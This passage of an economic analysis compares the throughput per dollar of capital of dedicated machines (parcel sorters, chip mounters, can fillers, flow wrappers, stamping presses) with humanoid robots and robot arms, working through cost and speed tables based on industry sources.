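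The sorters handle at least five times as many parcels per dollar as the centres, even though the centres' figures are rated capacities. Most of a centre's cost must therefore come from things other than the sorter, such as the building and the truck docks. At the prices the Postal Service paid, enough sorters for 45,000 parcels an hour would cost $30 million to $41 million, or 15% to 20% of the investment in Robakowo. Even if sorters were free, a centre like this would handle at most about a quarter more parcels per dollar.

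In the two tables, the humanoids handle more packages per dollar of capital than the sorters, but they do a different job. A station with three high-price humanoids handles 2.8 packages per hour per $1,000, nearly twice as many as the better of the two sorters. With low-price humanoids, it handles more than nine times as many as that sorter. Figure's robots put packages on a belt and left the rest to other equipment, whose cost the first table leaves out. The Small Package Sorting System reads each address and sends the package to one of 196 bins.

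### Who feeds the sorter

A sorter can't pick parcels out of a heap, so a person or machine has to feed it one parcel at a time, which is close to what Figure's robots were doing. The Postal Service recommends five people for each Single Induction Package Sorter, two to load packages and three to remove sorted ones. With a full crew, each loader would feed about 1,360 packages an hour. The larger model has five loading stations, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General, or about 950 packages an hour at each. Figure's rate of 1,248 an hour is between the two, so the humanoids look better suited to staffing a sorter than to replacing one.

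Slow loading often limits a sorter's throughput. At some sites, staff had to lift large packages with both hands, which slowed the whole machine. One facility raised its throughput from 2,166 to 2,578 packages an hour by adding a feeder belt and a mechanical dumper that tips containers of packages onto it. The newest sorters have this equipment built in, though employees at Avondale still spread the packages out with long sticks.

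Dedicated feeding equipment is therefore the humanoid's closest rival. The Avondale sorter has ten feeding lines, so each must handle about 5,000 packages an hour. Matching one line would take four humanoid stations, or 12 robots, at a total cost of $360,000 at the low price and $1.8 million at the high price. The line produces more per dollar if it costs less than the robots, but the Postal Service hasn't said what it paid. Robot arms also compete for this work. The sorter maker BEUMER planned to present autonomous robots that pick up and separate parcels at a 2026 trade fair, according to Warehouse News.

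A fairer comparison would have the humanoids do the entire job by hand, reading each address and carrying the package to the right container. Figure hasn't shown them doing this, but the Postal Service estimates that its small sorters for local delivery offices work 12 times as fast as people sorting by hand, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Repair and Maintenance of Package Sorting Machines at Delivery Units*.

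Two of Figure's robots could load the $1.8 million sorter with about 2,500 packages an hour. If the same ratio applies at that speed, a person sorting by hand would manage 208 an hour, or one every 17 seconds. Replacing the sorter would take 12 humanoids working at that pace, or 36 if each post needs three. On the same basis, the sorter would need six humanoids to staff its two loading posts. Both methods also need someone to take away the filled containers, so the comparison can leave that work out.

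| | Total cost, low-price humanoids | Packages per hour per $1,000 | Total cost, high-price humanoids | Packages per hour per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter loaded by humanoids | $2.0 million | 1.2 | $2.7 million | 0.9 |
| Humanoids sorting by hand | $1.1 million | 2.3 | $5.4 million | 0.5 |

The break-even price for a humanoid is about $61,000, above which the sorter is the better investment. If one robot could run each post without relief, the break-even price would triple to about $182,000, and even the high-price humanoid would be a better investment than the sorter.

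The ratio of 12 is the least reliable number here. Local offices probably sort to fewer destinations than a large plant does, and each extra destination lengthens the walk. If manual sorting in a large plant were half as fast, the sorter would replace 24 posts instead of 12, and the break-even price would drop to about $28,000, slightly below the low reference price. It is also unclear whether a humanoid could carry packages around a busy floor as quickly as a person. Still, the sorter's advantage is far less than a hundredfold under any of these assumptions.

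### Idle sorters and new buildings

Defenders of humanoids can reply that a humanoid needs no new building and can do other work when there are no parcels. The second point is well founded. Between March and May 2023, the Postal Service used 21 of its 90 active Single Induction Package Sorters on seven or fewer days a month for lack of packages. Even if such a machine ran around the clock on those seven days, its output averaged over the month would fall from 1.5 packages per hour per $1,000 to about 0.35. Managers objected that the machines also provide spare capacity for the holiday season, but four of these machines were just as idle between November and January.

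A humanoid would need other work on the other 23 days. It could load trucks or clean, but when a parcel centre has few parcels to sort, it also has few to load. Moving robots to other industries for most of the year and bringing them back for the holidays would bring a larger gain. Other parcel companies would need robots in the same weeks, though, so there might not be enough for all of them.

The argument that automatic sorters need expensive new buildings is weaker. It applies to a $207 million centre, but much of that money pays for space and docks that parcels need however they are sorted. Sorters can also go into existing buildings. The Postal Service assembled one of its newer machines, which handles 7,000 packages an hour, inside a working centre near Washington in less than seven months. It also moved some of its smaller sorters between sites, so that 93 machines served 108 facilities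 within 18 months.

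## Placing electronic components: chip mounters, robot arms and hands

Circuit boards suit dedicated machines better than parcels do. A single board can need hundreds of components, most of them smaller than a grain of rice and all supplied in standard packaging. The machines that place them are called chip mounters or pick-and-place machines. (A "chip" here is usually a tiny resistor or capacitor, not a processor.)

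### How a mounter places a part

Before a board reaches the mounter, another machine prints solder paste wherever a component will go. The mounter sets each component in the paste, and an oven later melts the solder. JUKI, which makes mounters, explains in its introduction *What is SMT-related equipment?* that factories often link several mounters in a line.

*Direct Drive Modular Mounter “GXH-3” Contributing to High Productivity* (Fukushima, Usui and colleagues, 2008) describes how a Hitachi chip mounter works. The components arrive on reels of tape, each in its own pocket. A feeder moves the tape forward one pocket at a time, so the next component is always in the same place. The head picks up 12 components by suction, one per nozzle, and carries them to the board at up to 2 metres per second.

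A camera photographs all 12 components on the way to the board, using a flash so that the head doesn't have to stop. Software takes about 5 milliseconds per component to work out how far it is off-centre or twisted, and the machine corrects the error before placing it. Other sensors measure the height of the board and the thickness of the component, because a nozzle that stops too high leaves the component loose and one that pushes too hard can crack it.

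The machine has four such heads, each on its own beam, and they fill two boards at once. Hitachi rated it at 95,000 components an hour.

### Twelve parts per trip

Let T be the time a head takes to travel from the feeders to the board and back, p the time to pick up and place one part, and n the number of parts it carries. Then

time per part = p + T/n

Suppose that T is 0.5 seconds and p is 0.11 seconds. These are assumed values, chosen because they reproduce the Hitachi machine's rated speed.

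| | One nozzle per head | 12 nozzles per head |
|---|---|---|
| Time per part, one head | 0.61 s | 0.15 s |
| Parts per hour, one head | 5,900 | 23,700 |
| Parts per hour, four heads | 23,600 | 95,000 |

The extra nozzles and the extra heads each make the machine about four times as fast. The nozzles probably cost less for the same gain, since another head also needs another beam and more motors. But the gain from adding nozzles shrinks, and going from 12 to 24 would add only 16% to the speed, because the head still has to pick up and place every part.

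Some makers rely more on the number of heads. In Circuits Assembly, Sjef van Gastel of the mounter maker Assembléon mentions a machine with 20 small placement robots that together place 121,000 parts an hour in a standard test. Each robot places only about 6,000 an hour, roughly as many as the one-nozzle head in the example.

### Rated speeds

The figures below come from Yamaha Motor for the YSM40R, from Yamaha Motor's *Surface Mounter* for the YRM20DL, from the brochure *YRM20 Premium High Efficiency Modular*, from Circuits Assembly for Hanwha, and from AEI's *ASMPT SMT’s New SIPLACE V Sets Manufacturing Bar High*. The ASMPT figures are for heads and the others are for whole machines.

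| Equipment | Rated parts per hour |
|---|---|
| Yamaha YSM40R, four heads | 200,000 |
| Yamaha YRM20DL | 120,000 |
| Yamaha YRM20, two high-speed heads | 115,000 |
| Yamaha YRM20, two intermediate heads | 98,000 |
| Hanwha chip mounters | up to 95,000 |
| ASMPT CP20 high-speed head | 52,500 |
| Yamaha YRM20, two heads for tall parts | 35,000 |
| ASMPT mixed-mode head | 28,000 |
| ASMPT head for large, odd-shaped parts | 6,000 |

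The fastest machine is no longer a current product, according to Yamaha Motor's *【Discontinued Product】Ultra-High-Speed Modular Z:TA-R YSM40R Overview*.

The YRM20 runs more slowly with heads that handle a wider range of parts. Its high-speed head takes parts up to 12 millimetres square and 6.5 millimetres tall. The intermediate head takes parts up to 100 by 55 millimetres and is only 15% slower. With the third head, which takes parts up to 30 millimetres tall, the machine runs at less than a third of its top speed.

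### From rated to effective throughput

Rated speeds assume ideal conditions. In the more realistic test set by an industry standard, IPC-9850, Yamaha's machines reach about 70% of their rated speed. The YSM40R drops from 200,000 parts an hour to 140,000, and the YSM20R from 95,000 to 66,000, according to Yamaha Motor's *Z:LEX YSM20R High-Efficiency Modular Mounter*.

Even the standard test can overstate a machine's output. Van Gastel points out that it may involve placing 400 identical capacitors, so several nozzles can pick up parts at once, which they can rarely do for a real board. Assembléon had an interest in criticizing the test, but van Gastel also gives an example in which the test understates output. On a phone production line, where the heads travel shorter distances, the machine with 20 placement robots is calculated to place 148,000 parts an hour, compared with 121,000 in the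 test.

Moving boards in and out takes time too. The process consultants Zarrow and Hall put a typical transfer at four to six seconds in *Can You Trust Pick & Place Machine Ratings?*. At 115,000 parts an hour, a machine fills a 400-part board in 12.5 seconds. If it then waits five seconds for the next board, it places only 82,000 parts an hour.

The best measurements come from *Modeling an SMT Line to Improve Throughput* (Vance and Vick, 2018), a factory study by the manufacturer Rockwell Automation and the mounter maker Universal Instruments. Boards took two to three times as long as simulations predicted, mainly because the factory was short of the right nozzles for its mix of parts. Some nozzles were also out of use, and operators varied in how they responded to problems. Cycle times fell to the simulated level once the factory fixed these problems, so much of the loss was avoidable.

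Changing from one product to another can reduce output more than slow placement does. I-Connect007 compares a machine that places 50,000 parts an hour and needs 45 minutes to change products with one that places 35,000 and needs 10 minutes. In a factory that runs around the clock, the slower machine places more parts if there are at least 12 changes a day.

There are only rules of thumb for overall losses. In *What is Your Real Output?*, Klaver (2014), also of Assembléon, puts actual speed at 60% of the standard-test speed, which is 60% of the maximum, so actual speed is 36% of the rated speed. Zarrow and Hall put typical output at 20% to 40% and call anything above 25% very good, but they count lunch breaks, which belong under utilization. At 36%, a YRM20 with high-speed heads would place about 41,000 parts an hour.

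### What a mounter costs

Makers rarely publish prices, but shipment statistics give a rough average. Japanese makers shipped 17,192 surface-mount machines in 2025, according to the Japan Robot Association's *Orders, Production and Shipments of Manipulators and Robots by Applications*. It doesn't list their value separately, but subtracting the categories whose value it does list leaves ¥676 billion for the surface-mount machines and 78,556 other robots together. If those other robots cost between ¥1.8 million and ¥4.1 million each, the range of averages in the published categories, a surface-mount machine cost ¥21 million to ¥31 million, or about $140,000 to $210,000 at 150 yen to the dollar.

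An older figure is similar. Yamaha sold 1,900 mounters in 2012, and the business that makes them had sales of ¥30.8 billion, according to Yamaha Motor's *Annual Report 2012*. That is at most ¥16 million per mounter, or about $200,000 at the 2012 exchange rate.

Prices in public purchases vary more. Britain's National Physical Laboratory paid £77,000 (about $100,000) for a pick-and-place system, according to Contracts Finder (2021), the government's procurement site. Newcastle University's *(NU/1609-13) Supply of a Pick and Place System* (2021) gives a price of £208,000, or about $290,000. Laboratories seldom need the fastest production machines, so these prices are a poor guide to the price of a YRM20.

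A reasonable guess for the installed cost of a YRM20 is $400,000, about twice the average price, to allow for its above-average speed and for feeders, nozzles and installation. This excludes the solder printer and the oven, which a factory needs however it places the parts. At that cost, the mounter places about 100 parts per hour per $1,000.

### Arms and tweezers

Small robot arms are much cheaper than the $180,000 reference arm. JARA's assembly robots averaged ¥1.8 million, or $12,000. Tripling that to cover everything around the arm gives an installed cost of $36,000.

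The Stäubli arm that moves a part in 0.3 seconds would place 12,000 parts an hour at its rated speed, or 4,300 if it lost the same share of that speed in practice as a mounter does. But the 0.3 seconds doesn't include stopping over a camera to check the part, and such a fast arm probably costs more than the average one. A rated time of one second per part is a more cautious assumption.

Suppose a person with tweezers and a magnifier takes five seconds to place each part, and a humanoid robot could match this. The second assumption is generous to the robot, since the parts can be less than half a millimetre long.

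| | Installed cost | Effective parts per hour | Parts per hour per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip mounter | $400,000 | 41,000 | 100 |
| Small arm, 0.3 s rated | $36,000 | 4,300 | 120 |
| Small arm, 1 s rated | $36,000 | 1,300 | 36 |
| Reference arm, 1 s rated | $180,000 | 1,300 | 7 |
| Humanoid, low price | $30,000 | 720 | 24 |
| Humanoid, high price | $150,000 | 720 | 4.8 |

The mounter is 57 times as fast as the humanoid but only 4 to 21 times as productive per dollar. Its output per dollar ranges from about the same as an arm's to about 14 times as high. The tie in the first two rows makes sense because a mounter is essentially a set of fast robots on a shared frame. This one does the work of about ten small arms and costs about as much as eleven. An arm could also carry several nozzles, which would narrow the gap further, though the extra weight would slow it down.

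Arms would still have trouble with accuracy. The YRM20 places parts to within 0.025 millimetres. An ordinary arm has slack in its gears and flex in its joints, so it would need good cameras and careful calibration to come close to that.

Here too, which option needs less capital depends on demand. The price of the mounter would buy 13 low-price humanoids, which could place about 9,400 parts an hour. In Van Gastel's example, a panel for four phones has 1,200 parts, or 300 per phone, so the humanoids could place the parts for 31 phones an hour. Below that rate, they would need less capital than the mounter. However, a factory with so little work could buy a smaller mounter instead, as the National Physical Laboratory may have done.

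### One operation, thousands of boards

A chip mounter can switch from phone boards to car electronics on the same day with a new program and a different set of reels. The YRM20 accepts boards from 5 centimetres square to 81 by 51 centimetres and holds up to 128 kinds of tape. The machine can't tighten a screw or pack the finished phone, so it is still a dedicated machine, but it is much more general than a die that stamps one car door.

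This generality eases the main problem with Drexler's chain of single-motion devices, which needs enormous sales of one product to stay in use. A mounter needs only enough orders for circuit boards of any kind. When a product is discontinued, the mounter's owner loses only the use of a program and perhaps a few special nozzles. Hewlett-Packard's Eclipse, by contrast, was built around one family of printers.

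The wider market also lets makers spread their design costs over thousands of machines. Eclipse performed 1.3 assembly steps per hour per $1,000, compared with about 100 placements for the mounter. The comparison is loose because a printer part is much harder to handle than a resistor on a tape, and the Eclipse figure is an average over every hour of the month.

Switching products takes time, mostly for rearranging feeders. Software can reduce this time by choosing one feeder arrangement to suit several products. For a batch of 225 car circuit boards of six types, Fukushima and colleagues estimate that this cuts the number of setups from five to one and total production time from 6 hours 2 minutes to 4 hours 22 minutes.

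The mounter also depends on work done elsewhere. Component makers pack every part the right way up in a tape pocket, so the mounter doesn't have to search for it. Electronics companies also replaced many wire-legged parts with flat ones, partly because machines can place flat parts more easily. Some of the mounter's advantage therefore comes from changing the product to suit the machine.

### Connectors and other awkward parts

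Large connectors, transformers and some power components still have legs that must go through holes in the board. Workers insert many of them by hand, and some factories use robot arms.

Mounters lose much of their advantage on large, odd-shaped parts. ASMPT's head for these parts is rated at about a ninth of the speed of its CP20 head. If throughput per dollar falls in the same proportion, the mounter's output would fall from about 100 parts per hour per $1,000 to about 12. A $36,000 arm could match that by placing a part every 8 or 9 seconds, and a low-price humanoid by placing one every 10 seconds. The high-price humanoid would have to place one every 2 seconds, which is much less likely.

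Inserting a component's leg into a hole is hard for a robot arm because the part and the gripper can hide the hole from the camera. *Learn to Position* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the arm tries to insert the part, moves slightly if it doesn't go in, and tries again. Simpler methods search along a fixed line or spiral, but this one uses earlier successes to estimate the most likely positions of the hole and tries those first. It took less time than the alternatives in tests with a power transistor, and the researchers have used it on an assembly line. Each failed attempt adds to the cycle time, a delay that a chip mounter avoids when it sets a flat part in solder paste.

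Soft parts such as cables are harder still. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot system that inserted and soldered three cables on each of 108 motors. 322 of its 324 operations succeeded. The robot took 159 seconds per motor, or an average of 172 including safety pauses and slowdowns, compared with 141 for experienced workers. It was nearly as fast as a person, whereas a chip mounter places chips dozens of times as fast as a person does.

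Placing a few connectors with robots can require almost as much capital as placing hundreds of flat components with a chip mounter. A board might have 300 flat components and five connectors that the mounter can't handle. A $400,000 mounter places the flat components in 26 seconds. If a robot needs 10 seconds per connector, it needs 50 seconds per board, so keeping up with the mounter takes two robots. Two low-price humanoids cost $60,000, two high-price humanoids cost $300,000, and two reference arms cost $360,000.

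## Filling cans and packing goods: continuous lines and picking robots

Robot arms and chip mounters have to stop, at least briefly, every time they pick up or place a part. A canning machine works on cans while they keep moving, and the fastest fill more than 30 cans a second.

### Filling a can while it moves

Cans reach the filler standing on a conveyor. A long turning screw spaces them evenly, according to *Innofill Can DVD can filler*, a data sheet from the German manufacturer KHS. A star-shaped wheel then passes each can to a large carousel with filling valves around its rim, and the can travels under one valve for most of a turn. Krones, another German manufacturer, says the valve comes down and seals the can, flushes it out, and lets in beer until a flow meter registers the right amount. Another wheel passes the full can to the seamer, a smaller carousel that folds the edge of a lid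 around the can's rim.

Each valve fills one can per turn, so

cans per hour = number of valves × turns per hour

Krones sells the same filler in many sizes:

| | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Filling valves | 28 | 182 |
| Cans per hour | 18,000 | 135,000 |
| Turns per hour | 643 | 742 |
| Time per turn | 5.6 s | 4.9 s |

The largest filler fills cans 7.5 times as fast as the smallest but turns only 15% faster. Almost all of its extra output comes from having more valves.

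A filler with more valves has to be bigger. KHS's compact filler has 60 valves on a circle 1.8 metres across and fills up to 50,000 cans an hour, according to Plastech's *KHS can filler processes a broad spectrum of beverages and formats*. At the same spacing, 182 valves would need a circle about 5.5 metres across.

Quick operations need fewer stations. An 18-station seamer at the Belgian brewery Martens closes up to 136,000 cans an hour, according to FoodProcessing's *Unstoppable*, an article supplied by KHS. At that rate, the seamer makes one turn every half second. Closing a can takes about a tenth as long as filling it, so the seamer needs about a tenth as many stations as the filler.

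Bigger cans slow the carousel because they take longer to fill. PKN Packaging News reports that one KHS line in Australia fills 1,500 cans a minute when they hold 375 millilitres and 1,200 when they hold 500.

Continuous motion also helps with fragile products. A machine that stops for each step repeatedly slows and accelerates the product, and the resulting forces limit the machine's speed. Mohan's *New System at Orkla Twist Wraps 1,800 Chocolates/Min* describes a wrapping machine that keeps chocolates moving at nearly constant speed. It wraps 1,800 a minute, compared with 1,200 for another fast model from the same maker.

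### What a canning line costs

Coca-Cola Europacific Partners, a large bottler, spent A$75 million on a new line at Richlands in Brisbane that can process up to 120,000 cans an hour, according to Metal Packager's *CCEP unveils $75m canning line to meet surging Monster demand* (2025). That is about US$49 million at the exchange rate Just Drinks used for the bottler's spending at Richlands, about 66 US cents to the Australian dollar. The line can therefore process up to 2.4 cans an hour per US$1,000 spent.

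Other lines do slightly better. The same bottler opened one at Kewdale in Perth for A$39.7 million, according to FoodProcessing's *CCEP's $39.7m can line upgrade in Perth increases capacity 40%*. *Coca-Cola Europacific Partners opens AUD $130m Victoria line* (Salivio, 2026) puts the cost of the bottler's can line at Moorabbin, near Melbourne, at about A$47 million. A smaller Indian line cost ₹110 crore (1.1 billion rupees), according to Business Standard's *United Breweries to commission Maharashtra canning line for ₹110 crore* (2026). The table assumes 90 rupees to the dollar.

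| Line | Cost | Rated cans per hour | Cans per hour per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richlands, new line | $49 million | 120,000 | 2.4 |
| Moorabbin | $31 million | 90,000 | 2.9 |
| Ellora, India | $12 million | 40,000 | 3.3 |
| Kewdale | $26 million | 90,000 | 3.5 |
| Richlands, upgrade of an older line | $15 million | 120,000 | 8.2 |

The upgrade, which PKN Packaging News prices at A$22.2 million, looks cheap because the bottler already had a line there.

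Stoppages may reduce these figures only a little. The Martens line achieved 98% efficiency in its acceptance test, though a new line with its maker's engineers present is likely to do better than the same line in ordinary production.

Most of the money goes on things other than filling cans. The Richlands project included three packing machines, automated vehicles and an X-ray unit that checks the seams, according to PKN Packaging News. It also included extra water treatment. None of the companies has published the price of a filler and seamer alone. The whole upgrade at Richlands cost $15 million, so $10 million for a filler and seamer that handle 120,000 cans an hour is probably a high estimate.

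### Three hundred humanoids at three hundred benches

Suppose robots do the same job at benches, each with a couple of filling valves and a small seamer. For each can, a robot has to put the empty can under a valve, move it to the seamer once it is full, and add a lid. Figure's parcel-sorting humanoids take 2.9 seconds per package. At that pace the three moves would take about 9 seconds, so a humanoid would produce about 400 cans an hour. Filling needn't slow this down, because the robot can handle one can while another fills.

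An industrial arm is faster than a humanoid, but it can't move an open can of beer at full speed without spilling it. We assume that the arm needs half the humanoid's time, that each bench costs $10,000, and that no robot needs another to relieve it.

| | Number for 120,000 cans an hour | Total cost | Cans per hour per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler and seamer | 1 | $10 million | 12 |
| Low-price humanoids | 300 | $12 million | 10 |
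| Industrial arms | 150 | $28.5 million | 4.2 |
| High-price humanoids | 300 | $48 million | 2.5 |

The filler does the work of 300 humanoids, a much wider gap in speed than in Kalanick's pancake example, but it is only 1.2 to 4.8 times as productive per dollar. If the filler costs $5 million, those ratios double. If each bench needs three humanoids because two are charging or cooling down, the output of the low-price humanoids falls to 4 cans per hour per $1,000, a third of the filler's figure.

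The difference would be smaller for the line as a whole, because the rest of the equipment would stay the same. With high-price humanoids in place of the filler and seamer, the Richlands line would cost about $87 million instead of $49 million, and its output per $1,000 would fall from 2.4 cans per hour to 1.4. These figures leave out the considerable floor space needed for 300 benches.

### Packing machines and packing robots

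Packing involves more variation than filling cans but less than general handwork. The products are usually identical, but they may arrive at odd angles, and a shop can ask for a different box next month.

Dedicated machines do the fastest packing. A flow wrapper folds a strip of film around a row of products, then seals the film and cuts it between them. One model from the Swiss-built Sigpack range is rated at up to 1,500 products a minute, according to Canadian Packaging's *Sweet Rewards*. In production, the biscuit company Leclerc runs each of its two lines at up to 700 bars a minute, according to Canadian Packaging's *Our new Syntegon 1,400/minute bar-wrapping/cartoning system is priceless*. A cartoner after each wrapper forms boxes, fills them with bars using robot arms, and closes them.

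The usual robot for light packing is the delta robot. Its motors stay on a fixed frame above the belt and drive three or four long, thin arms that meet at the gripper. Because the arms carry no motors, they weigh little and can speed up quickly. According to *Picking a winner and packing a punch* (2008), an article in robot maker ABB's magazine, *ABB Review*, earlier packing robots had heavy arms and couldn't keep up with human packers, who manage 60 to 100 cycles a minute.

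ABB's *IRB 365 FlexPicker* (2022) gives one delta robot's speed as 120 picks a minute with a 1-kilogram product. In that test, the robot lifts the product 25 millimetres, carries it 305 millimetres, lowers it and returns. With a longer and higher move, the speed drops to 90 picks a minute, about as fast as a quick human packer. Packaging Strategies mentions a faster delta robot that reaches 200 cycles a minute.

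Sources disagree about the speed of six-axis arms, the common industrial arms with six joints. Packaging Strategies gives a rule of thumb that delta robots are twice as fast as SCARA robots (arms that swing horizontally), which are twice as fast as six-axis arms. By that rule, a six-axis arm would make 30 picks a minute when a delta robot makes 120. But KUKA rates one of its small six-axis arms at 138 cycles a minute with the same load and over the same short path as in ABB's test. The rule may describe larger arms. A test cycle is also a poor guide to speed on a packing line, where the robot has to find and grip each product, and ABB itself recommends extended testing with a prototype.

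Delta robots can be cheap. Drives & Controls' *£5,500 delta robot can pay for itself within six months* reports that igus, a German plastics company, expects its model to cost $13,000 to $19,400 installed and to make at least 60 picks a minute. The company expects the robot to last about 15 million cycles, which it says is two years in a typical application. Running around the clock at 60 picks a minute, the robot would reach that number in less than six months, although the owner can replace the worn liners.

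Rival delta robots can cost more than $26,000 before integration. If integration triples the price, as assumed for the reference arm, the installed cost is about $80,000. This may be too low. *Robotics and automation for the food and beverage industry*, a guide from the Canadian development bank BDC, puts the cost of an industrial robot project at five or six times the price of the robot, which would also nearly double the installed cost of the reference arm.

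The price of a fast flow wrapper is less certain. BDC says case packers, which load products into shipping boxes, cost C$200,000 to C$400,000 for a production line, or roughly $150,000 to $290,000 at the exchange rate in Bhowmik (2026), *Coca-Cola Canada Bottling invests in Ontario facility*. A high-speed wrapper with its feeding equipment surely costs more, and the table uses a guess of $1 million.

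| Equipment | Job | Items per minute | Installed cost | Items per hour per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow wrapper | Wrapping | 700 | $1 million | 42 |
| Delta robot, low-cost | Picking and placing | 60 | $19,400 | 190 |
| Delta robot, standard | Picking and placing | 120 | $80,000 | 90 |
| Six-axis arm, rule of thumb | Picking and placing | 30 | $180,000 | 10 |
| Six-axis arm, KUKA's rated speed | Picking and placing | 138 | $180,000 | 46 |
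| Humanoid, low price | Picking and placing | 21 | $30,000 | 42 |
| Humanoid, high price | Picking and placing | 21 | $150,000 | 8.3 |

The humanoids again work at Figure's pace. A low-price humanoid as fast as a human packer would make 120 to 200 picks per hour per $1,000, about as many as the delta robots.

The wrapper's output per dollar looks mediocre compared with the other machines only because wrapping an item takes more work than moving it. If a humanoid needed six seconds to wrap a bar by hand, it would wrap 20 bars per hour per $1,000 at the low price and 4 at the high price. The wrapper would be 2 to 10 times as productive per dollar.

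Factories combine robots with dedicated machines. Syntegon, which makes the Sigpack machines, sells pick-and-place robots that lift chocolates out of their moulds and load them into a flow wrapper. The delta robot is a compromise between a general-purpose robot and a dedicated machine. It can switch from packing pretzels to packing cheese, but ABB's model carries only 1.5 kilograms and stays fixed above one stretch of belt.

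For simple jobs, a dedicated machine can cost less than a robot. BDC lists traditional case erectors, which fold flat cardboard into boxes, at C$45,000 to C$90,000, and versions built around a robot arm at C$120,000 to C$200,000. The robot arm can handle more kinds of boxes and later do other work, but a factory that only needs boxes folded would save no money by choosing it, even if it needs few boxes.

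### When demand is too small for the line

A factory that needs slightly more packing capacity can add one delta robot, but canning capacity usually comes in much larger amounts. The Kewdale line can make about 384 million cans a year, and Moorabbin's new bottling line can make up to 420 million bottles. According to Bhowmik, Coca-Cola Canada Bottling is spending $102.9 million on a line that will add at least 20 million cases a year, or 480 million cans at 24 to a case. The company calls the line its largest single investment.

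Economists call such capacity indivisible, because the owner has to pay for a whole canning line even if buyers want only a third of the cans it could fill. The Richlands factory can make 350 million cans of Monster energy drink a year, enough for current Australian demand, and has room for 100 million more, Food & Drink Business reports. Running without a break, the new line could process 1.05 billion cans a year. If it made only those 350 million, it would run for the equivalent of a third of all hours, and its average output over the year would be 0.8 cans per hour per $1,000 instead of 2.4. The line also fills cans with other drinks, so its actual output is probably higher.

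The break-even volume is the number of cans a year below which robots need less capital than the machine. It equals the machine's price divided by the price of one robot and its bench, multiplied by the number of cans one robot fills in a year. A humanoid that fills 400 cans an hour and works 80% of all hours fills 2.8 million a year. The $10 million filler and seamer cost as much as 250 low-price humanoids with their benches, which could fill 700 million cans a year, so that is the break-even volume.

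The right-hand column below shows the same calculation for a 28-valve filler, which handles 18,000 cans an hour. Assuming that price rises in proportion to speed, the small filler and its seamer cost $1.5 million.

| Robots need less capital below | Large filler, $10 million | Small filler, $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low-price humanoids | 700 million cans a year | 105 million |
| Industrial arms | 295 million | 44 million |
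| High-price humanoids | 175 million | 26 million |

A bottler would need 125 humanoids for 350 million cans a year. With their benches, the robots would cost $5 million at the low price, half as much as the large filler and seamer, or $20 million at the high price, twice as much as those machines.

KHS's compact filler is another alternative. It fills 50,000 cans an hour, so it could also produce 350 million a year if it ran 80% of the time. If cost is again assumed to be proportional to capacity, the filler and its seamer would cost $4.2 million, slightly less than the low-price humanoids. This assumption is rough, but there is some support for it in the Indian line, which costs no more per unit of capacity than Australian lines two or three times as fast. Lower construction costs in India may explain part of that.

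A very small economy could still do better with robots. If a million people drink 100 cans each a year, the 28-valve filler and a group of low-price humanoids need almost the same capital. For 100,000 people drinking at the same rate, four humanoids and their benches would cost $160,000 at the low price or $640,000 at the high price, both much less than the filler's $1.5 million. An even smaller canning machine might cost less than either the filler or the humanoids.

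Seasonal peaks and growing demand give bottlers reasons to buy more capacity than they need on average. The Kewdale line will run around the clock only in peak season, and its annual capacity of 384 million cans is about half of what non-stop running would give. Australian energy-drink sales are growing by almost 20% a year, and at that rate Monster would use up the 100 million cans of spare capacity at Richlands in about 17 months. In a fast-growing economy, such spare capacity would soon be used.

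Falling demand is harder to deal with. In October 2026 PepsiCo closed a bottling plant in Tennessee as its soft drink sales declined (Henry, 2026, *PepsiCo shuts Tennessee bottling plant amid sliding soft drink volumes*). A filler can switch to another drink or can size by changing a few parts, without the new dies a stamping press would need, but it can only fill containers. An owner could move the humanoids to other work and abandon only their $10,000 benches.

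## Forming sheet metal: stamping presses and robots that shape without dies

A stamping press needs new dies for every shape. Two robot arms can form a car door from a flat sheet without dies, working only from a design file. But they take hours to form a panel that a press line makes every few seconds.

### One panel per stroke

A die is a heavy metal block with the shape of the part cut into its face. The press closes a matched pair of dies on a flat sheet, called a blank (Cooper, Rossie and Gutowski, 2017, *An Environmental and Cost Analysis of Stamping Sheet Metal Parts*). A third tool, the blank holder, often grips the edge of the sheet to keep it from wrinkling as the dies draw it into shape.

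Most large car panels need several strokes, because the line also has to trim them and add finer shapes. BMW's press line in Spartanburg, South Carolina, has five stations, each with its own die. A feeder moves every panel one station after each stroke, so a finished panel leaves the line on every stroke. The line runs at up to 18 strokes a minute, according to Hatzel's BMW press release, *First North American press shop*. The press maker Schuler has a faster line that reaches 23 strokes a minute and can form two or four smaller parts per stroke.

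Presses for smaller parts run faster. Schuler reports that a press at the appliance maker Miele makes 45 strokes a minute when a strip of metal advances through several dies, or 24 in transfer operation, where grippers carry separate parts from die to die. A smaller strip-fed press reaches 60 full strokes a minute, or 90 when swinging back and forth through only part of its stroke, according to TU Dortmund's *Blanking- and forming press with servo drive, 4000 kN, Schuler MSD2-400*.

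### How two arms shape a sheet

Robotic incremental forming presses the sheet into shape a little at a time. The best-known company using it is Machina Labs in Los Angeles. In *This Machine Makes Custom Car Bodies in Days* (2026), a Relentless podcast interview, its chief executive, Edward Mehr, compares the process to a potter shaping a clay bowl.

A rigid frame holds the sheet by its edges, with a robot arm on each side. The arms pinch the sheet between two rounded tools and follow a programmed path, pushing the metal a little deeper with each layer. Two of the company's engineers, writing in *Advanced Manufacturing*, say that one arm then swaps its forming tool for a laser scanner, and software compares the result with the design and adjusts the path for the next attempt (Bordeenithikasem and Raeisinia, 2025). Mehr says a new part now takes four or five attempts on average. The company's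 early rocket-engine shroud for SpaceX took 25.

The tools have to cover the whole surface in closely spaced lines, so

forming time = area / (line spacing × tool speed)

A tool tracing lines half a millimetre apart has to travel 2 kilometres to cover a panel of 1 square metre, which takes 3.7 hours at 15 centimetres a second. The spacing and speed are assumed, but neither is easy to increase. Wider spacing leaves coarser lines in the metal, and *Evaluation of Incremental Forming of Sheet Metal with a Negative Die* (2025) cites research in which slower tool movement made the sheet easier to form.

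Published forming times are vague. Robohub's *Shaking Up The Sheetmetal Industry with Ed Mehr* (2023) gives "a few hours" for a large part, and Mehr says some early parts took several hours. Four hours per panel is a reasonable guess, though it may be too low. Machina Labs is planning a factory with up to 50 cells (a cell is a pair of arms with its frame and controls) that will make thousands of assemblies a year. If 50 cells each work 7,000 hours a year and together make 5,000 assemblies, each assembly takes 70 hours of cell time, about as long as 17 panels at four hours each.

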